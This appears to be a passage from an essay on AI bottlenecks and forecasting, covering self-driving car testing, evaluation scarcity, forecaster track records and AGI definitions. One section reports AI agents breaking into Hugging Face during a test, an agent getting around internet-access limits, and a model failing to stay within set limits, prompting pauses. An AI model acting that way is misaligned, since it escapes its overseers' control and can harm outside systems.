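Self-driving cars have a much longer record. Waymo began as a Google project that had cars on public roads in 2009. It opened driverless rides to the public in part of Phoenix in 2020 and in San Francisco in 2024. In February 2026 it said it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six metropolitan areas, so the service had become a real business but was still unavailable in most cities.

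Fortune (2017) listed hackers, unfinished federal guidelines, and politicians who might put drivers' jobs ahead of safer roads as obstacles to driverless cars. That year Congress considered two bills that would have created national rules and overridden some state ones. Neither passed. The R Street Institute, which campaigns for lighter regulation, blames safety campaigners in *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*.

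By 2019 the obstacle for autonomous vehicles was public trust. Axios' *Autonomy milestones in other sectors could build trust in AVs* (2019) suggested earning it first in mines and factories, then in retirement communities and on long-haul trucking routes. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* stressed failures that are hard to predict and that only extensive testing, mostly on real roads, can find. After safety problems at Tesla and Cruise, Scientific American called for proof of safety that the public and regulators could understand.

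These obstacles were real, but not all of them were holding the cars back when people named them. In 2017 nobody was selling rides without a human ready to take over, probably because the cars still couldn't handle enough unusual situations. Better laws or more trust wouldn't have changed that. Waymo launched in Phoenix without either bill becoming law, so national rules weren't necessary.

Prospect reports that Narayanan and Kapoor themselves attribute much of the delay to unusual situations that the technology couldn't handle. That is a lack of ability, so the years before 2020 support Patel's view better. The slow spread from city to city since then fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view better, because a company with a working service still needs permission, vehicles and local testing.

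Trains are a stronger example than cars because they run on rails and meet far fewer surprises, which makes them easier to automate. *Dude, where is my self-driving train* mentions driverless metros in Copenhagen since 2002, Singapore since 2003 and Dubai since 2009. People still drive most metro trains in New York, London, Paris and Tokyo. Since the technology already exists, the reason might be the cost of refitting old lines and opposition from staff.

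### How much testing is enough

Proving that a car is safe takes far more driving than showing that it works. Schneier on Security's *AI vs. Human Drivers* draws attention to a 2016 paper, *Driving to Safety*, about how many miles would be enough. Americans suffered about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. If a fleet has the same death rate, its chance of covering *m* miles without a death is about:

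e^(−1.09*m*/100,000,000)

A company's self-driving cars would need to travel about 275 million miles without a single death to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill no more often than human drivers. Cars as deadly as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of going that far without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than 12 years to cover that distance.

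A commercial service can collect the evidence much faster. If Waymo's 400,000 weekly rides averaged five miles, the service would cover 275 million miles in about two and a half years. But the public wants the evidence before wide use, which is the only way to collect enough of it. Companies can partly reduce this problem by starting in a few places and counting minor crashes, which happen more often than deaths. A major software update also weakens the old evidence, since the new version may fail in different ways.

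### Evaluation as the scarce input

In 2026 some researchers began to describe evaluation itself as the bottleneck for AI. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that experts who can write good test questions are becoming scarcer relative to the need for them. They model how well one question separates the leading systems as:

*d* = φ(θ − *c*)(1 − *z*)

Here θ is the question's difficulty, *c* is the ability of the best models, and *z* is how much developers or models have already seen of the question or prepared for it. The function φ is largest when difficulty matches ability. We can't tell which model is better from questions that all models pass or all models fail, or from leaked questions.

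Suppose a test has 100 questions and every leading model can answer the same 90. Only the other 10 separate the models. If one model would get 50% of such questions right and another 60%, it would take at least about 190 of them to tell the two apart reliably, and the test has only 10. As models improve, fewer people can write questions at the right level, and each question costs more. Esposito and Zhang also argue that companies will spend too little on good tests, because everyone benefits from them and the company that pays can't capture most of the value.

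Esposito and Zhang explain why good tests get more expensive, but they don't show that evaluation is the binding constraint on AI's use. They rely partly on chief executives' statements about reliability and testing, which are weaker evidence than what firms do. Their figures on expert pay come from micro1, a company that recruits such experts. A firm can also test a model on its own invoices without a benchmark that distinguishes the world's best systems from one another.

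Long projects are harder to check. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues found that the prompt was many thousands of lines long. Google hadn't released the prompt, the code or the agents' logs, so nobody outside the company could tell whether the agents had copied existing work. Even if the system was cheap to build, judging it would require access to this material and many hours of expert time.

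### Models that developers held back

In 2026, safety concerns also delayed models before customers could decide whether to adopt them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says that the company paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks that summer, and its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. The company's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a test in July. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) says that it paused its riskier practice environments for several weeks and stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities.

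OpenAI paused more work in September after an agent got around limits on its internet access. Reuters (September 2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, then reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model didn't reliably stay within the limits OpenAI had set for it.

Patel could call this another missing ability, since an employee who ignored such limits would be a bad employee. But the problem became more urgent as capability grew, because a weak model that ignores its limits can do little harm. If OpenAI can release the same model safely by adding outside controls, then a lack of controls was limiting its use, but if OpenAI has to retrain the model first, then the model itself was not ready.

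## What shifting bottlenecks mean for forecasts

The delay to GPT-6.1 Astra illustrates why distant goals are hard to forecast. Some obstacles become visible only after developers have cleared earlier ones.

### A model of one obstacle after another

Some people expect AI to keep overcoming obstacles, and others expect new obstacles to keep appearing. A small model, with numbers invented purely for illustration, shows how both groups can be partly right.

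Suppose AI faces one visible obstacle to some goal, such as doing a whole office job, and clearing it takes τ years on average. Another obstacle then appears with probability *q*, which also takes τ years on average to clear, and so on until no more appear. Suppose too that the waiting time for each obstacle is exponential, meaning that the chance of clearing it in the next month doesn't depend on how long it has already been there.

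Obstacles then fall at a rate of 1/τ a year, and each one that falls has a 1 − *q* chance of being the last. The goal therefore arrives at a steady rate of (1 − *q*)/τ a year, so the total wait is exponential as well, with a mean of:

τ/(1 − *q*)

The median is about 0.69 times the mean. If each obstacle takes a year on average, the results are:

| *q* | Average number of obstacles | Mean wait in years | Median wait in years | One chance in ten of waiting longer than |
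|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1.4 | 4.6 years |
| 0.8 | 5 | 5 | 3.5 | 11.5 years |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 6.9 | 23 years |

Obstacles falling quickly is evidence that τ is small, while repeated surprise at new obstacles is evidence that *q* is large. Amodei's examples are mostly of the first kind and Patel's are of the second, so Amodei can be right about τ and Patel about *q*. A smaller τ and a larger *q* can also cancel out. If developers learn to clear obstacles twice as fast, but *q* turns out to be 0.9 instead of 0.8, the mean wait is still five years.

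Laplace's rule gave an estimate of 0.8 for *q* from Patel's three surprises out of three, but three surprises could also easily happen if *q* were 0.6 or 0.95. If a forecaster allows for every possible value of *q*, weighted as Laplace's rule weights them, the median wait rises from 3.5 years to about 4.5. The one-in-ten delay rises much more, from 11.5 years to about 37, because *q* might be so close to 1 that new obstacles almost never stop appearing. A short record of surprises therefore supports a forecast with a fairly early median and a very long tail.

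The model treats all obstacles alike, which is probably wrong. Developers tend to clear the easy ones first, so later ones may take longer, though better AI may help to clear them.

### Parallel work and long lists of hurdles

The model also assumes that developers work on one obstacle at a time. If they know about five obstacles that each take a year on average, clearing them one after another takes five years on average. If separate teams work on all five at once, the average time to clear the last one is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5, or about 2.3 years. Memory makers, power companies and AI researchers do work at the same time, so adding up their delays would give too late a date. Parallel work helps less with obstacles that nobody has noticed yet.

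Forecasters can also make a goal look too unlikely by listing many hurdles and multiplying their probabilities. Ten hurdles with an 80% chance each give only an 11% chance of clearing them all. That calculation is correct only if each 80% is the chance of clearing that hurdle given that AI has cleared the earlier ones. If AI has cleared nine hard hurdles, AI research is probably going well, so the tenth should look easier. If the first hurdle has an 80% chance and each later one has a 95% chance once AI has cleared those before it, the chance of clearing all ten is about 50%. The multiplication also leaves out ways around a hurdle, and developers have found several.

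### Wrong about how long it would take

Forecasts from 2022 show how strongly such events can depend on each other. That year the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies and runs forecasting panels, gathered 169 people to make predictions about AI, climate technology and other subjects. Some were experts in those fields and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of the 172 questions to be settled. Four concerned AI tests, and these are the probabilities that each group had given to what happened:

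| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition maths) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four results were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would give the whole set a 1-in-32,000 chance. More likely, they underestimated how fast language models would improve, and that one mistake skewed all four forecasts. The tests and scores were clearly defined, so the error was about how long it would take to reach those scores.

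The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. For the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, the experts' median forecast was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. They expected machines to capture 320,000 to 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the machines captured about 10,000. So they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Both outcomes depended on building and paying for equipment, which a better algorithm does little to speed up.

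Individual forecasters in both groups did no better overall than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but there was no evidence that the median beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that many questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suits simple rules.

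The Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public, and the panel has made similar errors. In late 2025 its median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. That was about five years early, but the result is less dramatic than it looks. A reader pointed out in a comment on the post that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and earlier models had already solved three between them.

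In spring 2026, when METR's 80% time horizon stood at 1.5 hours, the panel's median forecast was 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The panel's forecast implied a doubling about every seven months, close to METR's average for 2019–2025, so the experts may have been extending that older trend. At the recent rate of one doubling every four months, the horizon would pass 6 hours by December.

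In 2016, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers when 32 specific tasks would become feasible. Levermore (2023), writing for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, checked the answers after six and a half years. He estimated that the researchers had expected about 9 of the tasks to be feasible by then, and judged that 10 were.

He also calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probability and the result, counting an event that happened as 1 and one that didn't as 0. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. They would have scored about 0.27 if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected everything 1.5 times sooner. The researchers' forecasts did better than the Institute's, but errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out, because AI had moved faster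 than expected in text and programming and more slowly in games and robotics.

Two of the robotics forecasts have since turned out very differently, which a single forecast for "robotics" would have hidden. The median date for a robot to beat people in a 5-kilometre race was 2026. The humanoid that ran the Beijing half marathon that April averaged about 12 minutes per 5 kilometres, faster than the human world record for the distance, though it had human help. The median date for a robot to fold laundry as well as a person was about the start of 2022. Four years later, robots were still much less reliable with jeans than with T-shirts.

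The public forecasting site Metaculus has a mixed record on AI. *Exploring Metaculus's AI track record* reviews settled AI questions, 64 of them yes-or-no and 88 about dates or quantities, and finds that the site did better than naive guesses. But *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* recounts that a 2021 analysis found weak and inconclusive signs that the site's users expected progress too soon, and that a 2023 analysis found them less accurate on some AI questions than on other subjects. Users did expect progress too soon when they gave a 90% forecast on Alexander's image bet.

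The site's dates for AGI moved much closer and then slipped. Sarma and colleagues describe estimates of this kind as falling from 50 years away to about five years away as of 2025, or roughly 2030. By July 2026 the median for Metaculus's "first general AI system" was October 2032. The slip doesn't necessarily mean that anything went wrong, because in the model above the expected wait stays the same until the goal arrives. A forecaster who never changed her mind about τ or *q* would still move her date back by a year every year, so only a faster slip is evidence that she has become more pessimistic.

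### Wrong about the obstacle

One of the State of AI report's yearly predictions was that investment in humanoid robots would trail off because companies would struggle to find products that customers wanted. Investment instead roughly doubled, from $1.4 billion in 2024 to about $3 billion in 2025. Figure raised more than $1 billion of the 2025 total at a valuation of $39 billion, 15 times its value 19 months earlier.

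State of AI's *Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids* explains that its forecasters named the wrong constraint. A lack of useful products may well have limited sales, but it didn't limit funding, because investors were paying for the chance that better AI models would make general-purpose robots possible. The forecasters might still be right about the robots, but they had treated whether humanoids would work commercially as the same question as whether people would keep funding the attempt.

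A forecaster can also identify the right obstacle but misjudge one number. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated that AI able to transform the economy would arrive around the 2050s, based on how much computing it would need and how quickly that computing would become available. Readers of Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's blog, have argued over why her date now looks too late. One side blames her low estimate of how fast algorithms improve, which came from the only study available at the time. A critic replies that when Cotra later moved her date earlier, she listed about five changes, and none was simply a higher value for that estimate. If the critic is right, Cotra had more freedom to reach an earlier date than her defenders suggest, since a forecast with many adjustable inputs can drift toward whatever answer sounds reasonable at the time.

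### Wrong about what counts

On 1 January 2018, Rodney Brooks published a long list of dated predictions about driverless cars, AI and space travel, and he has scored them every year since. Most take the form "no earlier than" a given year. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concludes that they have held up well and that he was, if anything, slightly too optimistic. For example, he predicted that electric cars would reach 30% of American car sales no earlier than 2027, and their share in 2025 was on track to be below 8%.

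This format favours pessimists. "No earlier than 2028" is correct if the event happens in 2029 or never happens, so someone could get a perfect record by naming dates far in the future. Brooks's opponents still did badly. He lists 20 predictions about self-driving cars that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none of those came true.

Brooks's hardest prediction to mark concerns driverless taxis. He said that no driverless service would pick people up and drop them off anywhere within its area of a major city before 2032. By his own account, Waymo offered something that "looks and feels like this" in San Francisco in 2024. But its cars call on remote workers when they get stuck, and Brooks says that people in 2018 understood "driverless" to exclude such help. He has created a marking category, "hemming and hawing", for cases like this.

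Brooks's original prediction didn't mention remote help, so it's unclear whether he was wrong. A passenger who wanted a ride without a driver would say he was wrong by eight years, but an investor who wanted to know whether the company could do without staff would say he wasn't.

Scenarios are easy to judge unfairly for a different reason. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and his co-authors, is a story with dates, so readers naturally check whether events are keeping up with it. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten points out that the most likely single year for AGI in such forecasts is earlier than the median. In the commenter's example, 2030 is the most likely year, but there is a 50% chance that AGI arrives after 2032. A story set in the most likely year would then probably run ahead of events even if every probability behind it were right. If events fall behind the story, the forecast is wrong only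 if they also fall well behind the forecasters' median or miss the milestones the forecasters gave for particular years.

### How definitions change the date

Published dates for human-level AI differ by up to 70 years, partly because forecasters answer different questions.

| Who answered, and when | What has to happen | Date by which they give it a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI": one system passes a short list of tests | August 2028 |
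| Metaculus users, July 2026 | "First general AI system": a harder list, including a robotics task | October 2032 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI beats top professionals in all office-type work | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | The same | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
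| AI researchers, December 2024 | Every occupation can be fully automated | 2098 |

A system could pass Metaculus's "weakly general" tests and still be unable to hold a job, because the tests are short and separate. The definition in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* is far more demanding. A commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. It can cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. People who think a single task AI does badly can hold back a whole job should expect this definition to be met late, even if AI improves quickly.

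The Institute's dates also assume that a majority of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gives this an 80% chance, and 2050 is the median date only if it happens. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 80% × 50%, or 40%. Given the experts' 75% date of 2065, the overall chance reaches 50% around 2057.

A definition can also be too strict and too loose at once. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* makes this criticism of Metaculus's general AI question. The question includes a robotics requirement, which might delay a "yes" for years after AI could do remote office work. But it doesn't require long projects or original scientific ideas, so a system might also pass without being able to do most remote jobs.

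The gap between the two answers from AI researchers is harder to explain. A machine that can do every task can also do every occupation, since occupations consist of tasks. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, yet it is 56 years later. Slow adoption shouldn't matter, because the question is about what machines could do, though some respondents may have had it in mind anyway. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the survey, says that the people who ran the survey aren't sure why the gap is so large. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the same problem in the previous round, with dates of 2047 and 2116.

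AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the answers to both questions. For that earlier round, the combined answer is a 20% chance by 2048, while the answer to the question about tasks is a 50% chance by 2047, and a journalist could accurately report either figure.

Small changes in a question's wording can also change forecasts. In 2016, when AI Impacts asked researchers for the year by which machines had a 50% chance of outperforming people at everything, the median answer was 40 years away. When it asked instead for the chance of this happening within 40 years, the median answer was 30%.

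Definitions don't account for all the disagreement. In 2022 a group of 33 superforecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048 under Metaculus's definition, according to 80,000 Hours. They answered before ChatGPT came out, which explains some of the difference from Metaculus's current forecast. Metaculus also attracts people who are unusually interested in AI. Sarma and colleagues write that even people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

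AI Impacts' sample has the opposite bias. Its latest survey went to people who had published at any of six academic venues in 2023, and about 10% replied. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less. Even so, the median date for machines doing every task was 2061 in the 2016 survey and has moved earlier in each round since, to 2059, 2047 and then 2042. When revisions keep going in the same direction, forecasters have probably been reacting too slowly to the evidence.

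### Writing a bottleneck claim that can be scored

Readers can check a bottleneck claim later if it specifies the constraint, a measure, a threshold, a date and the predicted effect of easing the constraint. The predicted effect is the most important, because it separates a binding constraint from something people merely complain about.

"Human review is now the bottleneck in AI programming" is a typical vague claim. It could be rewritten like this:

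| Part | Scoreable version |
|---|---|
| Constraint | The hours people spend reviewing code that AI has written |
| Measure | Changes that a team accepts each month and doesn't undo within 90 days |
| Threshold | A rise of at least 50% |
| Date | By 31 December 2027 |
| Consequence | Randomly chosen teams that get twice the reviewing hours reach the threshold, while teams that get twice as much AI-written code gain less than 10% |

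This version can fail in informative ways. If extra code raises the number of accepted changes as much as extra reviewers do, review isn't the bottleneck. If neither helps, the bottleneck is probably something else, such as testing or a lack of features worth building. If teams stop reviewing most changes and nothing bad happens, they have bypassed the bottleneck.

The forecaster should also attach a probability. Someone who gives this claim a 70% chance gets a Brier score of 0.09 if it comes true and 0.49 if it doesn't. One result is little evidence of a forecaster's judgement, but after 30 such claims readers could begin to tell whose judgement to trust.

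Published claims often lack one or two of these parts. Brooks's new prediction that robots' "deployable dexterity will remain pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036 has a constraint and a date. It still needs a measure, such as the share of a fixed list of household tasks that a robot completes in unfamiliar homes, and a score below which he would call dexterity pathetic.

Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments should rethink their plans if AI automates more than 50% of AI research, but there is no agreed way to measure that share. AI companies are best placed to supply a measure, but they may be reluctant to share it with competitors and regulators. Another trigger Sarma and colleagues suggest, AI that completes several-week software projects on its own, needs a success rate, because finishing one project in ten would justify very different plans from finishing nine in ten.

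### Separate forecasts for capability, reliability and use

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed why a forecast needs more than one date. Waymo's cars could treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, and they got through more than 7,000 of them that day. But they sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm it was safe to go. So many cars asked at once that answers came late, and stationary cars blocked junctions until Waymo paused the service. The cars had the capability, but the service wasn't reliable enough for a citywide blackout. By then the service was bringing in about $350 million a year, so many people were already using it.

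A forecaster could have been right about any one of these and wrong about the other two. Brooks says that people often assume research, hype, large-scale deployment and change in the wider economy will all move at the same speed. He didn't expect Waymo to be in 50 of the 100 largest American cities by 2028, partly because it was in only five at the end of 2025. It planned to reach ten in 2026, so it would then have needed to grow fivefold in a year.

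For an AI office assistant, capability might mean completing a week-long task half the time. Reliability might mean completing 99% of such tasks, or recognising the ones it can't do. Use might mean that a quarter of large firms give it such work every week. Suppose a forecaster gives capability an 80% chance by 2030, reliability a 50% chance if capability is achieved, and use a 40% chance if both are. Because each later probability is conditional on the earlier successes, the three can be multiplied to give a 16% chance of all three happening. Her forecast could accurately be reported as 80% for capability alone or 16% for all three.

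The three don't always arrive in that order. Programmers adopted AI widely while it still made frequent mistakes, because they could test its code and throw away what failed. Surgeons can't do that with an operation. How reliable a system must be before people use it depends on how much harm a failure would do and whether anyone can catch it in time, so forecasters should set the reliability threshold separately for each use.

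Forecasters should also predict funding separately. The humanoid robot companies raised billions before they had many satisfied customers. State of AI now tracks whether customers renew their contracts, how often people have to step in, and how much maintenance costs. Those figures would be better evidence about reliability and use than another large funding round, which would mostly reflect investors' confidence.
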